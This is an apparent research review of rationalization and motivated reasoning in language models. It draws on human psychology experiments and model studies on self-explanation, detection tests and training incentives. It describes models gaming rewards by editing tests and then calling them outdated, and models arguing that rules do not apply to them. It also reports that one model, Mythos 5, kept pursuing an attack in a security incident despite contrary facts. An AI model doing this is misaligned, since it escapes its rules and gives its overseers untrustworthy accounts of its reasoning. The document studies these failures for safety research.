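GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to find the evidence, Qwen3-Next often found it without opening it, and GLM-5 opened it but still made more mistakes. Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. These differences could arise without a motive. The models may have trusted the user, and a keyword search for the suggested name tends to return documents that support it. Such a search resembles the habit Snyder and Cantor found in people with no stake in the answer.

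Researchers need to examine what a model does with the evidence it finds, not just how often it checks, because more checking doesn't always help. When Xiao and Yu told models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate while opening it only slightly more often. In Brown and colleagues' study, the Claude judges gave in to the false note somewhat more often when they had investigated for longer, perhaps because unclear cases take longer to investigate.

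### 7. Ask an outside model to guess the reasons

Nisbett and Bellows found that observers could often guess people's explanations without seeing what those people had seen. In the version for models, researchers would change one factor at a time to find out which factors affect a model's decisions. They would then ask the model which factors mattered, ask a different model to guess from a general description of the task, and check whether the self-report is more accurate than the guess.

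If it isn't, the model may be confabulating from common sense, or its real reasons may be the obvious ones. The control is a task where common sense doesn't help, such as the one Atkinson and colleagues created by giving fictional characters random preferences.

### Training a model to explain itself

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain their answers by predicting how those answers would change if a certain part of the prompt were removed. That part was a hint in a multiple-choice question, an instruction about how to read a story of a personal dispute, or a description of the user's role in a request that the model might refuse. Anyone can check such an explanation by removing that part and rerunning the model. Before training, Qwen3-8B's explanations were right only 14–18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt.

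Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behavior, with a penalty for drifting from that behavior. It drifted somewhat anyway, so some of the explanations it was learning became out of date. On new prompts where the old and current behavior required different explanations, it described its current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for disputes and 63% for refusals. They call this "introspective coupling" because the explanations follow the model's current behavior even though the training examples describe its earlier behavior.

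They also copied activations between prompts to test whether the model's answers and explanations depend on the same computations. When copying changed the answer, it usually changed the explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89). The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fit its original behavior better than its current behavior.

Explanations also extended to behavior the model learned later. The researchers taught a model to answer nonsense questions without showing it any explanations of those answers. It explained them correctly 90.5% of the time, while a model that had not learned the answers did no better than chance. In another experiment, the researchers also trained the model on warm, empathetic conversations, which is known to increase sycophancy, and its explanations changed in line with its behavior.

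It is unclear when coupling occurs. When the researchers added errors to the training explanations, coupling appeared if at least 70% of the explanations matched the model's current behavior, but not if 60% or fewer did. Yet explanations from a Llama model also produced coupling, although they agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69% in that case. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete.

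They also trained a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B, as an outsider, to explain the first trained model. The outsider was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the first model explaining itself. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Karvonen and colleagues found, since their models predicted each other as accurately as they predicted themselves. However, the outsider's explanations drifted toward its own behavior, which would have lowered its score and may account for some of the gap.

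This training could help reveal which parts of a prompt affect an answer. It doesn't show whether the model weighed the evidence fairly. Guo and colleagues also did not have the model reason in writing before explaining its answer.

### Combining the tests

As with the probes in the previous section, even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when rationalization is rare. Suppose the true rate is 2.5%, within the range that Anthropic's classifier flagged in training, and a test detects 80% of real cases but also flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 episodes,

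250 × 0.80 = 200 true flags,

9,750 × 0.05 ≈ 488 false flags,

200 / (200 + 488) ≈ 29%.

So only 29% of the flags are right. If a second test with the same accuracy checks the flagged episodes, and its errors are independent of the first test's, 160 true flags and about 24 false ones remain. Then 87% of the remaining flags are right, but the two tests together miss 90 of the 250 real cases. If the second test instead repeats half of the first test's false alarms, about 244 false alarms remain and only 40% of the remaining flags are right.

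It therefore helps to combine tests that fail for different reasons. If two tests both produce false positives when a model is only deferring to the user, the second adds little to the first. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest running a probe before the model starts to reason, as a first check that takes little compute. Fresh copies of the model could then judge the evidence in the flagged cases, and researchers could refute the stated reasons in cases that still look suspicious. Training copies toward opposite conclusions takes too much compute for routine use, but it can provide examples with a known cause, which researchers can use to measure the accuracy of the other tests.

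Different combinations of results would also point to different problems. If copies of a model trained toward opposite conclusions interpret the evidence differently, but strong contrary facts still change their conclusions, their reasoning is motivated. If contrary facts have no effect and the copies replace each refuted reason with another, they are rationalizing. If a model defends choices that were swapped for its own, whichever option it favors, and explains itself no better than an outsider could, it is probably confabulating without a motive.

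Anthropic places the most confidence in results that compare the same grader's output across conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions. Most of these tests compare conditions, so they share this advantage. The comparison doesn't help if the grader is stricter in one condition than in the other, so graders should not know which condition they are grading.

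### Keep the scores out of training

Rewarding models for doing well on these tests could make the tests less informative, because a model could improve its score without reasoning any better. Penalties on written reasoning carry a similar risk, since they can teach a model to leave things out. A model rewarded for noticing swaps may learn to also deny choices it really made. One rewarded for checking welcome and unwelcome evidence equally may add pointless checks, and one rewarded for changing its conclusion when someone refutes its reasons may learn to give reasons that are hard to refute.

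The training used by Guo and colleagues is less vulnerable, because the correct explanation depends on what the model does when researchers rerun it, not on how convincing the explanation sounds. A model could still score well by making its behavior easier to predict. Guo and colleagues found no sign of this when they checked, but developers who use such training would still need separate tests of the result.

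Developers can instead change the incentives that produce rationalization and use the tests only to check whether that worked. Anthropic's tasks that reward a model for accepting failure are one example. The company had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it investigated the incidents, so it had not trained its newer models to do well on the 12 scenarios it later used to measure such reasoning. The newer models' better scores are therefore more credible than if they had been trained on those scenarios.

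## How far does the analogy with people hold?

A test borrowed from psychology can work on a language model even if models and people rationalize for different reasons. But those reasons affect what would fix the problem. A better reward may not remove the habit if models mainly copy it from human writing, and changing the text they learn from may not help much if the habit comes from reward.

### Six points of comparison

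The table compares the human experiments with the evidence on models.

| | People | Models | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the conclusion | Debaters' beliefs moved toward the side that organizers assigned them | Copies rewarded for opposite choices argued for opposite choices | Supported |
| What limits the argument | People stop at what they can plausibly defend | Conclusive evidence ended Claude Mythos 5's original plan in one incident, but 16 factual statements didn't end its attack in another | Supported in one case, contradicted in the other |
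| Who is being persuaded | Possibly other people | Models wrote excuses that no judge read | Untested: a persuadable reader might still increase rationalization |
| What the reasoner remembers | A fading memory of the choice | An exact transcript, and activations from earlier text | Contradicted |
| Whether the reasoning causes the act | In choice blindness, the reasons come after the choice | The reasoning usually comes before the act and can change it | Contradicted |
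| Whether defending a choice changes later ones | Opinions shifted further when people argued for altered answers | Earlier text shifts later answers | Supported within a conversation |

In Kunda's account, a person's argument for a desired conclusion has to satisfy a dispassionate observer. A reward that depends only on the outcome imposes no such requirement, because a bad argument gets the same reward as a good one if it leads to the same action. One of Howe and Carroll's models argued for writing a racist essay, and few observers would have accepted its argument.

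A model can reread its transcript to check what it did, whereas a shopper in the jam study had only a memory of the earlier taste. Once a summary replaces a long transcript, though, the model is closer to the shopper's position.

Correcting someone's explanation of a choice can't undo the choice, but changing a model's reasoning before it acts can prevent the action. This contrast doesn't always hold, since the debaters' one-sided preparation shaped their beliefs, and Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation had little effect on whether it attacked.

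The shift in people's opinions lasted at least a week in Strandberg's study. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so a similar shift wouldn't carry over to the next conversation unless the model saves notes or developers train on the transcript.

### What is human rationalization for?

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, which would explain why people look for reasons that support their own side. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, since someone who believes a false story doesn't show the signs of lying. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman cites both theories for cases where people try to make their behavior look better, for example by claiming that they ate the last cookie to spare everyone else the awkwardness.

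Training has a counterpart to this only if something that reads the reasoning also affects the reward, as a persuadable judge does. Khursheed and colleagues' models argued their way out of following their rules without such a reader, although they may have learned to do so in earlier training that rewarded persuasion. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory would have a closer counterpart if developers penalized activations that look like lying, because a model whose activations matched its excuse would escape the penalty.

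Cushman focuses on why people come to believe the reasons they invent. In one study he describes, experimenters tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two vacation destinations, such as Greece and Thailand, and participants then liked the "chosen" destination more. This looks like a plain mistake, because preferences should determine choices, not the other way around.

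Cushman answers that many actions come from instinct, habit or social norms, which contain useful information that the person has never put into words. For example, an infant who crawls to a high edge pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then invents that belief to explain the action, and adopts it, it has learned something true. Cushman concedes that this process would do harm if people acted only on sound reasons and mistakes, because it would then spread the mistakes into their beliefs.

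Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate. Stafford disputes the strength of the evidence for rationalization in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. Cushman's theory implies that preventing people from rationalizing should make their later plans worse, which experimenters could test.

Models can also acquire habits without reasons and justify them afterwards, as Chua's team's models did. On Cushman's account, such justifications could be useful if the reward behind the habit was sound. For example, a coding agent might learn to double-check one library function because unchecked calls to it kept failing. If the agent explains that the function is unreliable, it correctly states the lesson behind its habit. Another agent might learn through the same process, but with a flawed reward, to edit the tests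 and explain that they are outdated. That explanation helps the agent earn reward because it is false, which is closer to what Thomas and Sarnecka describe.

### Reinforcement learning in the brain

These theories suggest why people might rationalize but not how the brain does it. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander proposes that people learn to rationalize much as they learn to avoid pain.

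Alexander concludes that some brain regions learn from reward, while those that work out what is true are mostly protected from it. If you visit a place full of lions and one mauls you, your brain should become less likely to produce plans like that. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if the visual cortex learned from reward in the same way, it would learn not to recognize lions, and you would be unable to avoid them.

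Alexander thinks many tasks involve both kinds of region. Turning your head to check whether a yellowish blob is a lion is an action, but its purpose is to find something out. Someone who suspects they are behind on their taxes may learn not to open the budgeting program, because opening it has always felt bad. Politics would be similar, since people have to decide which sources to read and how much attention to give each. He presents all this as speculation.

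He collected several objections from readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. One wrote that he had misunderstood reinforcement learning, which compares actions given the situation. If there is a lion, running away is better than staying, so a learner that handled evidence correctly would benefit from recognizing lions. On this view, people avoid tax letters because they expect the unpleasantness of opening them to outweigh the benefit.

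Other readers argued that being eaten is a much larger loss than a ruined day, so long-run reward would favor accurate vision. Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but never sells. A red arrow always feels bad, and nothing punishes the investor for misreading it, yet the investor doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Something other than eventual reward must be keeping vision accurate.

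A commenter who had trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments suggested that thoughts compete for attention according to

salience = probability of being right × value if right.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model in one of the security incidents thinks there is an 80% chance that its target is real and a 20% chance that it is simulated. If the first idea is worth 1 because it means giving up the task, and the second is worth 10 because it allows the task to continue, their saliences are 0.8 and 2, so the less likely idea gets more attention. Ranking ideas by salience is a sensible way to decide which to investigate, but it produces motivated reasoning if the reasoner treats the most salient idea as the most likely.

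Another reader preferred the social explanation, that people are more convincing when they sincerely believe what benefits them. Alexander answered that this explains why people are biased but not how. Genes can't easily specify a new way of processing information, but they wouldn't need to if the brain's existing reinforcement learning produces the bias by itself.

Language models generally lack the protected regions that Alexander imagines. RL adjusts weights that the model uses both to interpret evidence and to choose actions. A model's reading stays accurate mostly because misreading usually lowers its reward. A coding agent that misreads the code will fail the tests, but one that misreads the rule against editing the tests may pass. This predicts that the model will stay accurate about whatever its reward depends on but become unreliable about rules and permissions. The incident evidence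 partly fits, since Mythos 5 could usually read the system outputs correctly out of context but rarely did so while working on its task.

### Do models copy rationalization from people?

If models pick up rationalization from human writing, they should show it even without a reward for any particular conclusion. Experiments with personas suggest they can. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) assigned eight personas, covering four political and demographic attributes, to eight models. The personas made models up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate data on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Prompts designed to reduce the bias mostly failed.

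These are the largest effects, so typical ones were smaller. The gun control result is also suspiciously strong, because Kahan and colleagues' finding with a similar problem has mostly failed to replicate in people. The models may have been portraying partisans the way people describe them in writing, including in articles about Kahan's experiment.

*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) shows that a persona can distort a model's reasoning even when it gives the model no conclusion to favor. A model's scores on reasoning tasks were 33% lower on average when it took on the persona of a physically disabled person than when it took on an able-bodied persona. People with disabilities have no motive to get such questions wrong, so the lower scores reflect a stereotype rather than motivated reasoning.

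Pate and colleagues tested ten models without personas, and the models mostly failed to reproduce human motivated reasoning. They also gave some models demographic profiles for a study about fracking and carbon nanotubes, but those models still didn't match the human pattern. Models may therefore imitate motivated reasoning mainly when they are given a persona whose position on the issue is well known, such as a political persona on gun control.

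Later training can also weaken errors that a model picked up from human text. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave OpenAI's models trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The models made more human-like errors as they grew larger, but the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

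### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. They often reduce it by changing the belief. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is deadly and is less likely to quit than to question the evidence or remember a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes.

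*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o for a similar effect. The model wrote a positive essay about Vladimir Putin in 50 conversations, a negative one in another 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in 50 more. The researchers then asked it to set the essay aside and use its broad knowledge to rate Putin on four questions. Compared with the unrelated essay, the positive one raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations and the negative one lowered them by 1.8. These effects are much larger than those in people.

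A model's earlier text always influences what it writes next, so this result alone doesn't require anything like dissonance. In people, the shift is much weaker or absent when someone orders them to write the essay. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran 900 more conversations. In half of them, they told GPT-4o which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table shows the average ratings, standardized so that 0 is the average of all the conversations.

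| Essay | No choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one. The essays' quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, didn't explain the increase. But unlike in people, about three quarters of the gap was there without a choice.

Lehr and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that GPT-4o has some functional analog of a self, though they describe it as probably a form of mimicry. A text predictor would show the same pattern for a simpler reason. People who volunteer to praise a leader are more likely to like him than people who are ordered to, so a freely chosen essay is better evidence of its writer's opinion. A model that continues the text in the most likely way should therefore give more extreme ratings after a freely chosen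 essay.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times and had the user supply the essay in some conversations. The ratings shifted toward the essay's position whoever had written it, which counts against the idea that GPT-4o was justifying its own behavior. But they didn't repeat the comparison between free and forced essays, so they haven't explained why choice made a difference, beyond pointing out that small changes in a prompt can have large effects.

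In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues write that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. They also deny treating GPT-4o as a person, saying they claimed only that it mimics dissonance. If that is all they claimed, both sides could accept that the model reproduces a pattern from human writing, and the experiment offers no evidence that reward played a part.

### Separating imitation from reward

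Reward and imitation may each explain a different part of rationalization. Imitation could explain why Howe and Carroll's model copies argued for their options instead of just choosing them, but it can't explain why they favored opposite options, because the copies had learned from the same human text.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a design that could help separate the effects of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from those of fine-tuning, in which it learns from example instructions and answers. They studied 32 cognitive biases in two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which had originally been fine-tuned on different sets of examples. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on both sets, three times per set. Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning examples.

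"Planted" may be too strong a word, because some of the biases barely showed before fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the two models scored 0.04 and −0.03 after pretraining, and −0.32 and 0.50 after their original fine-tuning. Pretraining seems to have influenced how each model responded to later training. The study also didn't use RL or measure rationalization.

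A version for rationalization would vary the pretraining text and whether reward acts on the reasoning. Researchers would pretrain some small models on ordinary text and others on text with most rationalizations removed. They would then reward all the models for breaking a rule, some with written reasoning off and others with it on, until every group broke the rule equally often. Finally, they would turn reasoning on for all the models and count the violations that followed an argument that the rule didn't apply. The results below are invented.

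| | Reward with reasoning off | Reward with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 60% | 80% |
| Rationalizations removed | 15% | 20% |

In this example, human text makes a difference of 45 percentage points even when reward never acts on the reasoning. Rewarding the reasoning adds 20 points after ordinary text but only 5 after filtered text, which would mean that reward mostly strengthens a habit models learn from people. Imitation alone would make the two columns match, while reward alone would make the two rows match, with higher values in the second column.

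Results from Williams and colleagues and from Chua's team suggest that the top left figure would be well above zero, since their models rationalized even though they had not produced rationalizations during training. The bottom row would be hard to obtain, because people justify themselves in almost every kind of writing and a filter would miss many examples. Swapping the training of existing models would be easier but less informative, because they have all learned from human rationalizations.

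### Can a model be "motivated"?

Some researchers object to describing models in psychological terms at all. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* cautions that human-like responses don't imply human-like cognition. Cummins and colleagues argue that everything a model writes depends on its context, so researchers shouldn't add a self to the explanation without evidence that it's needed.

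Models' accounts of themselves are a good reason for caution about the analogy with people. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini said it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work.

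However, the definition of motivated reasoning used so far only compares how a model handles the same evidence when it favors different conclusions. It doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything or what it says about itself. The definition can still apply when the context explains the output, because a prompt that slants how the model reads evidence is part of the context and one of the causes the definition is meant to capture.

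Comșa and Shanahan similarly count a model's report about itself as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. In their example, a Gemini model correctly estimated that its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, had been set low. It inferred this from how consistent its own responses had been. This meets their definition without any claim about consciousness. The example also shows that such a definition can require little. Another reader of the same responses could have made the same inference, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard the model showed no special knowledge of itself.

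Defining motivated reasoning without reference to feelings makes claims about it testable, but readers may still associate the word "motivated" with feelings. "Biased reasoning", the term Anthropic used in its incident report, avoids this association but doesn't specify where the bias comes from. A term that names the suspected cause, such as "reasoning slanted by reward", is clearer than either.

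### What to borrow from psychology

Psychology is most useful as a source of experiments. Researchers have spent decades finding ways to separate the effects of motives from those of prior beliefs, and real reasons from plausible ones. Much of that work applies to models whether or not they resemble people internally. The field's failures are also useful because they show how often people's arguments fit their conclusions suspiciously well for innocent reasons, which is a caution for anyone who sees the same pattern in a model.

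The analogy is less reliable for explaining why models rationalize. Cushman describes several theories in which people rationalize to protect their self-image or self-worth. No experiment described so far shows that a model has self-worth to protect, so a developer shouldn't expect reassurance to make a model more honest. Anthropic's research model did quit more readily when told it could stop without penalty, but that message also changed what the model was allowed to do.

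Models may also lack a stable set of opinions behind their answers. In two studies, Pate and colleagues measured how closely support for a policy correlated, across conditions, with ratings of the arguments for and against it. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.90 in people, but in models they ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in one study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the other. A model's opinion of a policy therefore predicts how it will judge the arguments less well than a person's does.

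People report that dissonance is unpleasant, and physiological measurements support them. The most tempting assumption to carry over to models is that they have hidden feelings too. Investigators who read the doubts Mythos 5 recorded in private notes as a confession of guilt may stop looking for what caused the behavior.
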